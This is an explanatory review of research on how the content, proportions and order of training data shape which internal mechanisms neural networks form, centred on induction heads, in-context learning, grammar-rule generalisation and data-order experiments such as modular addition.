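# Choosing training data and schedule to shape which internal structures a neural network forms

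## What does it mean to shape a network's internal structure through its training data?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The people who train it choose a collection of examples and a measure of error, called the loss. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss over the examples. For a language model, the examples are texts split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the loss at each position is large when the network gave a low probability to the token that came next. The procedure the finished network uses to make predictions forms during training. Nobody writes it down, so researchers who want to know it have to examine the network's internals.

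Shaping a network's internal structure through its training data means influencing which procedure the network learns by choosing what it sees in training, how much of each kind, in what order and when. This is worth trying because two networks with the same loss may compute their outputs differently, and may then give different outputs on inputs unlike those they trained on.

### Training runs and circuits

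Let q be the data distribution, that is, the frequencies with which different examples x turn up, and write ℓ(x, w) for the loss on example x at weights w. Training looks for weights that make the following quantity small:

L(w) = average of ℓ(x, w) over examples x drawn from q

The standard training algorithm is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, it takes a small batch of examples, computes the direction of weight change that would lower the loss on that batch fastest, and moves the weights slightly in that direction.

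A network's weights start at random values and its training examples arrive in shuffled order. A single number, the seed, usually fixes both. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) collects training runs of the Pythia language models from ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run lasted 143,000 steps and has 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Within a size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests hardly depended on the seed, apart from two unstable runs, but the individual answers agreed much less. Agreement between pairs of seeds settled at about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Models with similar scores can therefore behave quite differently, though disagreement over answers does not yet establish that they work by different means.

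*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses "mechanism" to mean the organisation of a network's internal signals and operations that together produce some behaviour. One way to describe a mechanism is as a circuit, which is a set of the network's parts, with the connections between them, that jointly carry out an identifiable computation. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the most studied parts are attention heads. Each token position holds a vector of numbers, and a head moves information from earlier positions to later ones according to attention weights, which sum to 1 across the available positions.

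### The induction circuit

The best understood circuit in language models handles repeated text. For example, the rare name "Dursleys" recurs in the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, and the tokeniser splits it into "D", "urs" and "leys". At the second occurrence, the network has read "D" and "urs" and has to predict the next token. General statistics of English help little with such a rare name, but the first occurrence, a few lines earlier, shows that "leys" follows.

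Two attention heads in different layers retrieve the "leys" that followed the first "urs". In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies into each position some information about the token just before it, so the vector at the first "leys" also records that "urs" preceded it. In a later layer, an induction head attends from the second "urs" to positions marked as preceded by "urs", including the first "leys", and its output raises the probability of "leys" as the next token. Together the heads implement an algorithm, [A][B] … [A] → [B], that works for any tokens A and B and doesn't rely on a stored table of phrases.

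*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads form abruptly, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the models improve sharply at using earlier text to predict later text. On the Harry Potter passage, they get much better at predicting "leys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" has so far always preceded "Dursley" and the circuit repeats what came before. This error is useful evidence of the circuit, since a model without the circuit would be less likely to make it.

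Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their ability to use earlier context, which is causal evidence that the heads support this ability. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had mostly correlational evidence.

Researchers detect the circuit by computing a prefix-matching score for every head. Olsson and colleagues generate 25 random tokens, repeat the sequence four times and record where each head attends. The tokens are random so that memorised phrases can't help. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) defines the score as the average attention from a token to the tokens that came directly after its earlier copies. Because the sequence repeats every 25 tokens, those are the tokens 24, 49 and 74 places back. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of the 1,024 heads score 0.3 or more, and some reach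 0.98.

The score covers only half of the definition, because a head must also copy what it attends to, and attention weights alone cannot establish that. Researchers still use the score because heads that score high usually do copy. For example, *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) uses it as a behavioural proxy and adds a baseline, the attention paid to a randomly chosen earlier token.

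### Why low loss does not fix the mechanism

Suppose that in every training document that uses "Mrs" more than once, "Dursley" follows it each time. From the second use onward, a network could predict the next word with a lookup rule, which always predicts "Dursley" after "Mrs", or a copying rule, which predicts whatever followed "Mrs" earlier in the document. Both rules make the same predictions at these positions, so they have the same loss there, and training longer on this data won't create a difference in loss that would lead SGD to favor one. The rules differ on a document about Mrs Potter, of a kind the training set excluded. After the first mention of her name, the lookup rule still predicts "Dursley" when "Mrs" appears, while the copying rule predicts "Potter".

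The obvious remedy is to add documents about other families, which the lookup rule predicts poorly. This is enough to favor the copying rule over the lookup rule, but not over every alternative, such as a rule that copies only after titles. As long as the data leave some cases uncovered, one can invent more rules that fit the data equally well.

A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this phenomenon its usual name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, then stress-tested them on inputs chosen to probe particular weaknesses. The models covered computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and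 the prediction of clinical risk from health records. In all four areas, models that did about equally well on ordinary test data performed differently on the stress tests.

They distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which the training data reward the wrong rule. One skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions, because ink did predict cancer in its training images. We would expect every seed to learn that defect, whereas in the underspecified case the defect varies from seed to seed. Fixing the ink problem through data means removing a misleading cue, while fixing underspecification means adding examples that distinguish between rules that fit the existing data equally well. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) uses an underspecified task with two rules for judging strings of brackets.

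### What counts as a data intervention

There are four levers: the content of the data, the proportions of its parts, their order, and the timing of a change. One formula holds them all. If ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, and aᵢ(t) says how much that example counts at step t, then training at step t pushes down

Lₜ(w) = Σᵢ aᵢ(t) ℓᵢ(w)

The content of the training data determines which examples appear in the sum, and their proportions are the relative sizes of the aᵢ. A curriculum is a planned order, such as easy examples before hard ones, and it makes the aᵢ depend on t. Timing is when a given change starts or stops, with everything else held fixed.

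Reweighting multiplies the loss of chosen examples by a factor. Doubling an example's loss has, on average, the same effect on the gradient as showing the example twice as often, so reweighting can be treated as a change to the training data even though it is applied through the loss. The equivalence is looser for single tokens, because a token can't be shown again without the text before it. A change to the loss function itself alters what counts as an error or adds a penalty, for instance on large weights.

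Other interventions shape a network's structure without changing its training data. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's information directly into its search, a step that otherwise requires a previous-token head. One-layer models, which otherwise never form induction heads, then acquired the ability, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Gradient routing, which Barez and colleagues describe as a training-time method, restricts which weights chosen training data can update. Researchers can also delete heads or edit weights after training, as in the knock-out experiments.

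Ordinary data curation also adjusts the training data and schedule, but its usual target is a validation loss or benchmark score, as Wang and Murfet point out. A data mixture that improves the score may do so through any internal mechanism.

### From data to behaviour in four links

*You Are What You Eat*, a February 2025 position paper by Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, makes the fullest case for why the mechanism should be the target. They write about AI alignment, which they define as ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants. They observe that most alignment methods, from fine-tuning on instructions to learning from human preferences, work by altering the data a model effectively trains on. This affects behaviour indirectly. Patterns in the data shape the loss landscape, which shapes the course of training. Training then shapes the model's internal structure,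 and that structure shapes how the model behaves on new inputs.

The loss landscape is the surface one gets by assigning to every setting of the weights its loss as a height. That data shape it is true by definition, because L(w) is an average over the data. The substantive claim is that particular patterns leave particular traces in its geometry, and that these traces affect which solution wins. Here the paper draws on singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics due to Sumio Watanabe. The theory concerns the posterior, a probability distribution over weights given n examples. For a region of weights around a solution with loss ℓ and complexity λ, the negative logarithm of its share of the posterior is, up to smaller terms and a constant common to all regions,

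n ℓ + λ log n

The complexity λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is lower when more changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged. A simple solution has more posterior probability than a more accurate one, whose loss is lower by δ and complexity higher by Δ, as long as n / log n is below Δ/δ. For example, with Δ = 10 and δ = 0.01, the simple solution is favored until n reaches about 9,100 examples. This is more worrying than underspecification because even data that single out one best solution may yield a simpler, slightly worse one.

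However, the mathematics is proved for Bayesian inference, and networks train by SGD. The paper offers one close parallel to link the landscape to training. Small transformers trained on regression problems first approached a simple solution that generalises, then moved to a more complex one that memorises, which is the order the formula would predict. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD need not find the weights the posterior favours, and Wang and Murfet still call the correspondence a hypothesis.

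Most of the evidence linking training to structure comes from one small design, a two-layer transformer with only attention heads. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) reports that the model learns which token tends to follow which during its first 900 steps. It then learns longer common phrases, while the heads that will later form the induction circuit begin to exchange information. Previous-token heads form next, followed by induction heads. The measurements also show a fifth stage, but *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists its main developmental changes as undetermined.

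In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated the complexity of individual heads in the same architecture throughout training. Heads with the same function traced similar curves. Two induction heads ended with nearly equal values on general text but different values on computer code, and the one with the higher value turned out to specialise in punctuation and syntax. The researchers changed the data used for measurement but did not retrain the model on different data, so their results show a correspondence between data and structure but not that one caused the other. They also acknowledge that the true complexity values for transformers are unknown, and they trust the ranking of heads more than the numbers.

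Whether such stages are visible in large networks is uncertain. Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote several of these papers, said in *Embryology of AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that small systems show clear transitions but nobody expects hundreds of clean steps in the curves of large ones.

The paper describes its claim that structure determines generalisation as a "position". The induction circuit gives the claim some support, since its heads work on strings of random tokens that no training text contained, and removing the heads removes the ability. But one well-behaved circuit is limited evidence for a claim about networks in general. The paper also responds to two objections. The first is that trial and error may be enough for alignment. The paper answers with an analogy to steam engines, which became safe at high pressure only with the help of thermodynamics, though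 an analogy offers only limited support. The second is that the understanding the paper calls for may be out of reach, and here it points to recent successes in finding interpretable structure in large models.

As of early 2025, the chain as a whole was an argument, though experiments had tested some of its links. Its usefulness depends on the answers to two questions.

Testing whether training data affects a network's internal structure requires training networks that differ only in their data, repeating this with enough random seeds to distinguish the effect from chance, and then comparing the structures that form.

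Deliberately producing a chosen internal structure requires specifying it before training, working out which data should produce it, and avoiding many unwanted changes along the way. Patterning, a method proposed by Wang and Murfet, attempts to compute the data from the desired structure. In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues found that researchers had demonstrated separate steps of monitoring a network during training and intervening when it leaves a set range, but that no published system ran the whole loop at scale.

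## Can the content of the training data decide which mechanism forms?

Researchers have tested this by varying a property of the data that they suspected mattered, then training a transformer on each version.

A change in the training data can affect whether a mechanism forms, when it forms, or how strong it becomes. These effects are easy to confuse. If training stops early, a mechanism that would have formed later looks like one that never forms, and a weak mechanism may score below the threshold researchers use to detect it.

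Some of the experiments examine attention heads, while others examine only the network's answers to test inputs for which two candidate procedures give different outputs. Those answers can show which rule the network's outputs follow, but several internal mechanisms could implement the same rule, so the answers are weaker evidence that the data changed the mechanism.

### Storing labels or copying them from the input

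A network that labels pictures of handwritten characters can store each character's label in its weights during training, or it can copy the label from a labelled picture of the same character earlier in the input. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) built training data on which both strategies can work, then varied it to see which one a 12-layer transformer would learn. The pictures came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets. Each input contained eight labelled pictures followed by one unlabelled picture. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could always succeed by storing labels. In some inputs, which Chan and colleagues call bursty, the final character also appeared three times among the eight labelled pictures, so copying worked too.

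Two tests measure copying and storage separately. The first uses characters that were left out of training and reassigns their labels in every input, so the network can succeed only by copying. The second uses characters from training with no matching example in the input, so the network has to rely on stored labels. Raising the share of bursty inputs improved copying and weakened storage. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, with 90% of inputs bursty, did the same. The lower frequency of each character doesn't fully explain this result, because the network trained on 1,600 characters stored labels more slowly even when compared at the same number of exposures per character.

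In these runs every character was equally common, and no network was good at both copying and storing labels. Chan and colleagues then made the frequency of the x-th most common character proportional to 1/x^α, where a larger α means a more skewed distribution. At α = 0, the networks copied labels but did not store them. When the distribution was heavily skewed, they stored the labels of common characters but lost the ability to copy. At α = 1, a single network did both well, storing the labels of the ten most common characters while still copying labels for unfamiliar ones. Word frequencies in natural languages follow the same pattern, with α near 1. Chan and colleagues caution that the best α may depend on the training setup.

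All of this evidence is behavioural. It also leaves some doubt about whether the data determined which ability formed or how long it lasted, since some networks copied at first and later relied on stored labels. Barez and colleagues cite later work in similar settings where in-context learning faded while the training loss was still falling. A network that fails the copying test at the end of training may therefore have passed it earlier.

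Architecture also mattered. Recurrent networks, an older design that processes input one step at a time, never did better than chance at copying, even with the same data and number of weights.

### Memorising tasks or solving new ones

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) examines how many different tasks a transformer must train on before it can solve new ones. It uses small regression problems whose ideal predictor can be written down. Each task is a hidden vector w of eight numbers. The network receives up to 16 example pairs (x, y), where y = w·x plus noise of variance σ², and predicts each y from the pairs before it. The training data used a fixed list of M hidden vectors, and Raventós and colleagues varied M.

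There are two natural ways to estimate w from the examples:

Memorising: ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Ridge regression: ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The memorising estimate is a weighted average of the M training vectors, with more weight on those that better fit the examples so far. No predictor has a lower expected loss on the training tasks. In the standard formula for ridge regression, X stacks the inputs and y stacks the answers. Ridge regression does not use the list of training vectors, and it is optimal when w is drawn from a Gaussian distribution.

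With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer performed like the memorising estimate and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved gradually towards ridge regression. To locate a threshold in this gradual change, Raventós and colleagues tested the effect of more training data from the same set of tasks. They found the threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Below it, more data made the predictions more like the memorising estimate, while above it, more data made them more like ridge regression, even though the memorising estimate would have given a lower training loss.

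Raventós and colleagues tested whether networks trained on many tasks would memorise them if trained for longer, which would mean that the data had only delayed memorisation. They trained a smaller transformer for two million steps, four times the usual length, and its threshold stayed between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. With few tasks, the network's predictions first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, at a step that grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks. Near the threshold, the predictions did not move away at the later step given by this formula, or at any other point in the run. This is fairly good evidence that the number of tasks affects whether the network ends up memorising, though no finite run can rule out that it would do so later.

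The threshold depends on more than the data. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered it. Lengthening w from 8 numbers to 32 raised it from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁶. Anyone using task diversity to choose between the two solutions would have to find the threshold again for each training setup.

Raventós and colleagues compared the networks' trained weights but did not identify the parts that carry out either estimate. Networks trained on many tasks lay in the same low-loss region as a network trained on unlimited tasks. The loss rose steeply along the straight line in weight space from that network to one trained on fewer than 2¹³ tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, such a barrier suggests that two networks use different mechanisms, but the absence of a barrier does not guarantee that they use the same one.

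### Linear and hierarchical grammar rules

English grammar has a similar ambiguity. To turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, one can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Here they are the same word, "does". In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", they differ. Moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives a correct question. The main-clause rule is hierarchical because it depends on how clauses nest, whereas the first-auxiliary rule is linear because it depends only on word order.

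Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained six-layer transformers on questions that both rules get right. They varied a separate part of the data, a set of sentences that the network only had to repeat. Some of these sentences were center-embedded, with a second clause between the subject and verb of the main clause, like "who doesn't sing" above. Others were right-branching, with the second clause at the end.

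Each condition had 50 seeds, and every network got the ambiguous questions right. None of the networks trained without center-embedded sentences learned the hierarchical rule, but most of those that repeated only center-embedded sentences did.

The added sentences included no questions, so they never directly penalised the linear rule for forming questions. Qin and colleagues explain the effect through next-word prediction. In right-branching sentences, a verb sits close to its subject, so nearby words are enough to predict it. Center-embedding puts clauses of varying length between the two, which makes tracking the nested structure more efficient. On this account, a network that has learned the structure for one task also uses it for the other.

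A second task, changing past-tense verbs to the present tense, gave a similar result. The verb has to agree with its subject, but the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun. When 5% of the training sentences were center-embedded, most seeds scored below chance on right-branching test sentences that distinguish the rules. At 50%, most seeds succeeded on both kinds of sentence.

Mixed data made the outcome less predictable. Qin and colleagues combined 50,000 questions with 50,000 sentences to repeat, and varied the proportion that was center-embedded. In many runs, accuracy on the distinguishing questions rose and fell throughout training, while accuracy on ordinary test questions stayed perfect. Every run that settled ended at either 100% or 0% on the distinguishing questions, and some mixtures produced both results. For those mixtures, the data determined only how likely each rule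 was, and the seed determined which one a network learned.

The variety of the sentences also mattered. Qin and colleagues held the number of center-embedded sentences at 50,000 but varied how many distinct syntax trees, or grammatical structures, they contained. With fewer than 5 trees, training was stable, but the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had trained on. Between 5 and 20 trees, training was unstable. With 50 or more, networks reliably learned the general hierarchical rule. When 99% of the sentences were right-branching, the same three regimes appeared, except that high variety led to the linear rule. Variety affected whether a general rule formed, much as the number of tasks did for Raventós and colleagues, while the type of sentence affected which rule formed.

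The many seeds make this strong evidence about behaviour. It is weaker evidence about mechanism, because Qin and colleagues identified the rules from the models' accuracy rather than their circuits. They used a vocabulary of only 72 words and acknowledge that the findings may not carry over to larger models.

### Repetition and the induction circuit

Researchers can score the induction circuit's heads directly. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) used the prefix-matching score to study all three outcomes, mostly in a two-layer transformer with 50 million weights.

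They began with timing. If a batch contains B sequences of C tokens each, induction heads appear after about this many weight updates:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

The formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens, for batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and about 780 updates, or 407 million tokens, for batches of 512 such sequences. With larger batches, the heads therefore form after fewer updates but more tokens. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference.

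Batch size and sequence length complicate experiments on training content. Longer sequences naturally contain more repetition, for example, so changing the length also changes the amount of repetition. Aoyama and colleagues isolated the effect of repetition by fixing both settings and selecting text according to how many chunks contained a repeated bigram, a pair of adjacent tokens. More repetition made the induction heads' scores climb faster and end higher. It had no statistically significant effect on when the heads appeared, but the correlation was −0.64 over a small number of runs, so a real effect on timing remains possible. When only 30% of the chunks contained a repeated bigram, no induction heads formed.

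To find out what decides whether the heads form, Aoyama and colleagues generated text from the bigram statistics of web pages and controlled two quantities. Frequency is the proportion of tokens that complete a pattern A B … A, where induction could make a prediction. Reliability is the probability that B comes next, so that the prediction would be right. They trained 60 models on different combinations and fitted a boundary between those with and without induction heads:

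reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

At a frequency of 0.01, reliability has to reach about 0.89 for induction heads to form, while at a frequency of 0.9, about 0.16 is enough. The same number of completed repeats can lead to different results. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 produced induction heads, but a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1 did not. This makes sense if the circuit forms because copying lowers the loss, since copying a token that is usually wrong would not help.

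However, repetition alone was not enough. In fully synthetic data with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, no head reached a high prefix-matching score if each token was drawn independently of the one before. Some of these runs showed partial induction-like behaviour on other measures, so the result depends partly on the measure used. Close to the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, the heads formed only when token frequencies were skewed as in natural language and the tokens also fell into categories with similar uses.

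The findings on timing are harder to reconcile with other work. *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) reports that models with three different batch sizes all learned to copy from context after about 38,000 updates, whereas the formula would predict a different number for each batch size. That paper measured copying accuracy in the models' output, while Aoyama and colleagues timed the rise of attention scores in individual heads, which may explain some of the disagreement. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that longer contexts slow the emergence of induction heads in a synthetic task, but Aoyama and colleagues found that longer contexts generally reduce the number of updates needed on natural text. Discussing a similar conflict with another synthetic study, they point out that a longer context provides more repeats to learn from but also makes the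 right token harder to find among distractors, and the balance can differ between tasks.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, help explain why so many things affect when an induction head forms. They trained two-layer transformers on character-labelling tasks and held chosen internal signals fixed throughout training to test how each part of the circuit contributes to its formation. They identified three smaller circuits that develop gradually and whose interaction may produce the abrupt change in loss. One of them copies the label to the output, which earlier researchers had often assumed was easy. The data can affect the timing by speeding up or slowing down any of these three circuits.

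### Removing the benefit of copying

If induction heads form because copying lowers the loss, making copying useless should prevent them. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this in a transformer with one billion weights. They trained it on 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, once in the ordinary way and once with a method called Hapax. Hapax gives a token zero weight in the loss if it and the token before it appeared together earlier in the context, because induction could then have predicted it. These tokens stay in the input, and they made up 31.7% of the total.

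Şahin and colleagues tested copying by giving the models a repeated sequence of random tokens. The Hapax model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Twelve of the ordinary model's 128 heads had a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with one in the Hapax model. Attention scores alone understate the change, because six of the ten highest-scoring heads in the Hapax model lowered the probability of the token that induction should copy, compared with two in the ordinary model.

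The Hapax model had fewer tokens to learn from, which could have weakened copying by itself. Şahin and colleagues therefore trained a control model that ignored the loss on the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, copying accuracy was 93.7% in the ordinary model, 93.5% in the control and 13.3% with Hapax, so the drop depended on which tokens were excluded from the loss. The main comparison used one seed, but two other seeds gave similar results. Ordinary training produced 8 and 9 high-scoring heads in those runs, and Hapax produced 1 and 2.

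Hapax weakened the circuit but did not eliminate prefix matching, and Şahin and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word, so they form even when copying brings no benefit. To see what later heads would do with their output, the researchers inserted signals from the fourth layer of a partly trained model into an untrained one. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were also among the strongest at the end of ordinary training. The random initial weights may therefore give some heads a slight tendency towards induction before any training.

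Before settling on Hapax, Şahin and colleagues tried penalising the attention pattern of induction heads without changing the data, but the model learned to copy by attending to neighbouring positions instead.

They mainly wanted to know what else would be lost. Olsson and colleagues had argued that induction heads play a major role in learning from context generally, beyond literal copying. Şahin and colleagues tested 34 tasks in which the model must produce the answer rather than copy it, such as giving "Cairo" for Egypt after seeing other countries with their capitals. Average accuracy was 20.6% for the ordinary model and 19.5% for Hapax. But in some tasks the right answer can happen to appear among the examples, so copying still helps. With those cases excluded, the ordinary model scored 15.1% and Hapax 22.1%.

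These averages are low and hide some large differences. On three sentence-level tasks, such as judging sentiment, Hapax scored 9.4% against 39.2% in the standard test, and 18.1% against 4.7% when the answer could not appear among the examples. The results are evidence that, at this scale, these abilities don't require the abrupt formation of strong induction heads. Induction may still contribute, since the Hapax model could still copy to some extent.

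Other heads may explain why so much survived. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from "concept-level" induction heads, which copy whole words and support tasks such as translating them. The two kinds work independently. Disabling the token-level heads made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. Concept-level heads formed about equally well with and without Hapax, so the intervention was reasonably selective.

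Şahin and colleagues also tested a stricter version, which was less selective. It also ignored the loss on tokens that only resembled an earlier pair, such as those that differed only by a leading space. In total, this excluded 52.5% of tokens from the loss. Copying accuracy fell by 89%, but average accuracy on the 34 tasks also fell, to 10.9%, presumably because some of the additional tokens carried information that the model needed for other things. Wang and Murfet also reweight tokens to suppress induction, but they compute the weights from measurements of the network instead of choosing them by a rule.

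Barez and colleagues note that controlled experiments on data are rare at larger scales because they are expensive. One exception they describe is a 2026 study by O'Brien and colleagues, who trained three models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, using differently filtered versions of the data. Filtering removed the models' knowledge of topics used as stand-ins for dangerous biology. It is easier to target what a model knows than how it computes, because one can often tell which facts a document teaches but not which circuit it will strengthen.

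## Does the order of the data change what is learned, or only how fast?

A trainer can change the order in which a network sees its training data without changing the content. A curriculum usually goes from easy examples to hard ones, but a reverse curriculum starts with the hard ones. Staged training divides a run into phases that use different mixtures of data.

These practices often change more than the order. If aᵢ(t) is again how much example i counts at step t, its total exposure over a run of T steps is

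Aᵢ = aᵢ(1) + aᵢ(2) + … + aᵢ(T)

Two runs differ in order alone if Aᵢ is the same in both for every example. A run that starts with only easy examples and gradually adds hard ones usually doesn't meet this condition, because the easy examples come up more often in total. If it produces a different mechanism, the cause may be the changed proportions of easy and hard examples.

Even when two runs use the same total data, comparing them doesn't fully isolate the effect of order. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, usually shrinks during a run, so an example moves the weights less if it comes late. Many optimisers also keep running averages of past gradients, so earlier examples affect later updates. In a survey of such effects, *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) found no agreed test that separates the influence of data order from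 that of the optimiser's state or the path through weight space. They suggest comparing pairs of runs that share a seed, with one small change made to one of them, such as swapping two stretches of data or resetting the averages.

### Small and inconsistent gains in accuracy

Most research on curricula asks whether they improve accuracy. Bengio and colleagues showed in 2009 that going from easy to difficult examples can speed up training and improve generalisation, according to the history in LeDoux's *The Order Is The Message* (2026). Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur ran thousands of ordering experiments for *When Do Curricula Work?* (2021). When they trained to convergence on clean data, they found only marginal benefits, most of which they attributed to the changing size of the training set.

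Recent results on language models are also mixed. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025), Jia, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the same 20,000 mathematics problems in different orders. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.5% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, when the training data was shuffled, 70.9% when problems with the most reasoning steps came first, and 60.4% when those with the fewest came first. On the harder MATH test, the same three orders gave 18.6%, 20.3% and 21.9%. Sorting by other measures of difficulty produced different rankings, and no order was best in every case. Each test had 512 problems, so a score has a standard error of up to about two percentage points, and many of the smaller differences may be noise.

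Jia and colleagues also found that easy-to-hard training made the models more cautious, while hard-to-easy training made them more confident. Caution and confidence are properties of the probabilities a model assigns to its outputs, which can change while the circuits behind them stay the same, so this result doesn't show whether data order changes which circuits a model learns. The small gains in the older trials don't show this either, because two orders could give the same accuracy through different circuits.

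### When order can change the final solution

If the loss has a single minimum and training continues until the weights reach it, the order of the data affects only the speed of learning. Starting with easy examples may get the weights there sooner, but once training uses the whole data set, they converge to the same point wherever they start.

*An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) works out a case of this kind. In a teacher–student model, one network learns from labels that another, fixed network produces, and the task is simple enough to calculate the average course of learning. When the student saw each example once, a curriculum made it learn faster. When it could store examples and replay them, the advantage disappeared in standard networks. It returned when a penalty tied the weights in the later phase to those from the earlier one. In its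 simplest form, the loss in the second phase becomes

L₂(w) + (γ/2) ‖w − w₁‖²

where w₁ is the result of the first phase and γ sets the strength of the tie. The minimum of this sum depends on w₁, so the first phase affects the final solution however long the second one lasts.

*Why Do Animals Need Shaping?* (2024) applies a similar approach to tasks composed of simpler ones, as when a trainer teaches a mouse the parts of a task before the whole. The choice of curriculum affected training time and robustness to noise during training. These effects on the course of learning don't necessarily mean that the network ends with a different mechanism.

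Large networks have many weight settings with almost no loss, but this does not by itself mean that the order of the data affects which one training finds. In linear regression, for example, different orders can lead to the same weights even when infinitely many settings fit the data. Take a model that predicts w·x, start at w = 0, and train by SGD on squared error. Each step adds a multiple of the current input x to w, so w is always a weighted sum of the training inputs. If two orders both reach zero error, at weights w and w′, then w − w′ is also a weighted sum of the training inputs. It is also at right angles to every training input, because both settings make the same predictions on those inputs. Only the zero vector satisfies both conditions, so w and w′ are equal.

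This argument holds only if there are enough weights to fit every example. With too few, each step improves the fit to one example but worsens the fit to others, so the final weights depend partly on which examples came last. In this model, overparameterisation (having more weights than the data require) therefore weakens the effect of order.

The argument doesn't carry over to deep networks, where the direction in which an example pushes the weights depends on where the weights already are. LeDoux uses a standard expansion to describe the consequence. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the loss on two batches at the current weights, H_A and H_B the matrices of second derivatives, which describe curvature, and η the learning rate. After a step on A, the gradient for B is approximately g_B − η H_B g_A. Doing the same calculation in the opposite order and subtracting gives the effect of a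 swap on the weights:

(A then B) − (B then A) ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Since η is small, a single swap usually matters little, and under random shuffling the effects of many swaps tend to cancel. LeDoux argues that they can add up if the same order repeats in every epoch (full pass through the data). They can also matter when a small change in the current weights would lead to a different solution. However, the expression is generally nonzero in linear regression too, where the final weights don't depend on order, so a large effect on individual steps doesn't show that the network learns something different.

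### Repeating the same order

LeDoux tested this on addition modulo 9,973, where the answer is the remainder of a + b after division by 9,973. LeDoux trained a two-layer transformer on 300,000 pairs, about 0.3% of possible pairs. The main runs used the same pairs and initial weights, and each pair appeared once per epoch.

| Order of the pairs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sorted by the remainder of a after division by 99, then by a; repeated every epoch | 99.5% by epoch 487 |
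| One random order, repeated every epoch | 99.5% by epoch 659 |
| A new random order every epoch | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs |
| Sorted by the correct answer; repeated every epoch | 0.01% after 5,000 epochs |

The network with a new order each epoch memorised its training pairs, while the two successful networks learned a general solution. Both represented numbers using waves that repeat around a circle of 9,973 positions. Under the first order in the table, the strongest frequency was 101, which is 9,973/99 rounded to the nearest whole number. It was the strongest by epoch 3, and it was the strongest for all six seeds, although each seed had different initial weights and different training pairs. One of these six networks never exceeded about 25% accuracy, but 101 was its strongest frequency too. No single example contains the number 99, so this is good evidence that the order shaped the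 representation. In the network with the repeated random order, the first frequency to become the strongest was 2,205.

The contrast with reshuffling is less certain, because LeDoux ran the reshuffled baseline with only one seed and the network might have generalised with longer training. Reshuffled networks did generalise in a smaller version of the task, with a modulus of 97 and training on 26.5% of the pairs. With strong weight decay, they took 253 epochs on average, compared with 230 for each repeated order, sorted or random. With weak weight decay, they took 1,776, compared with 1,375 for the sorted order and 1,206 for the repeated random order. Order therefore mainly affected speed when the network had plenty of examples.

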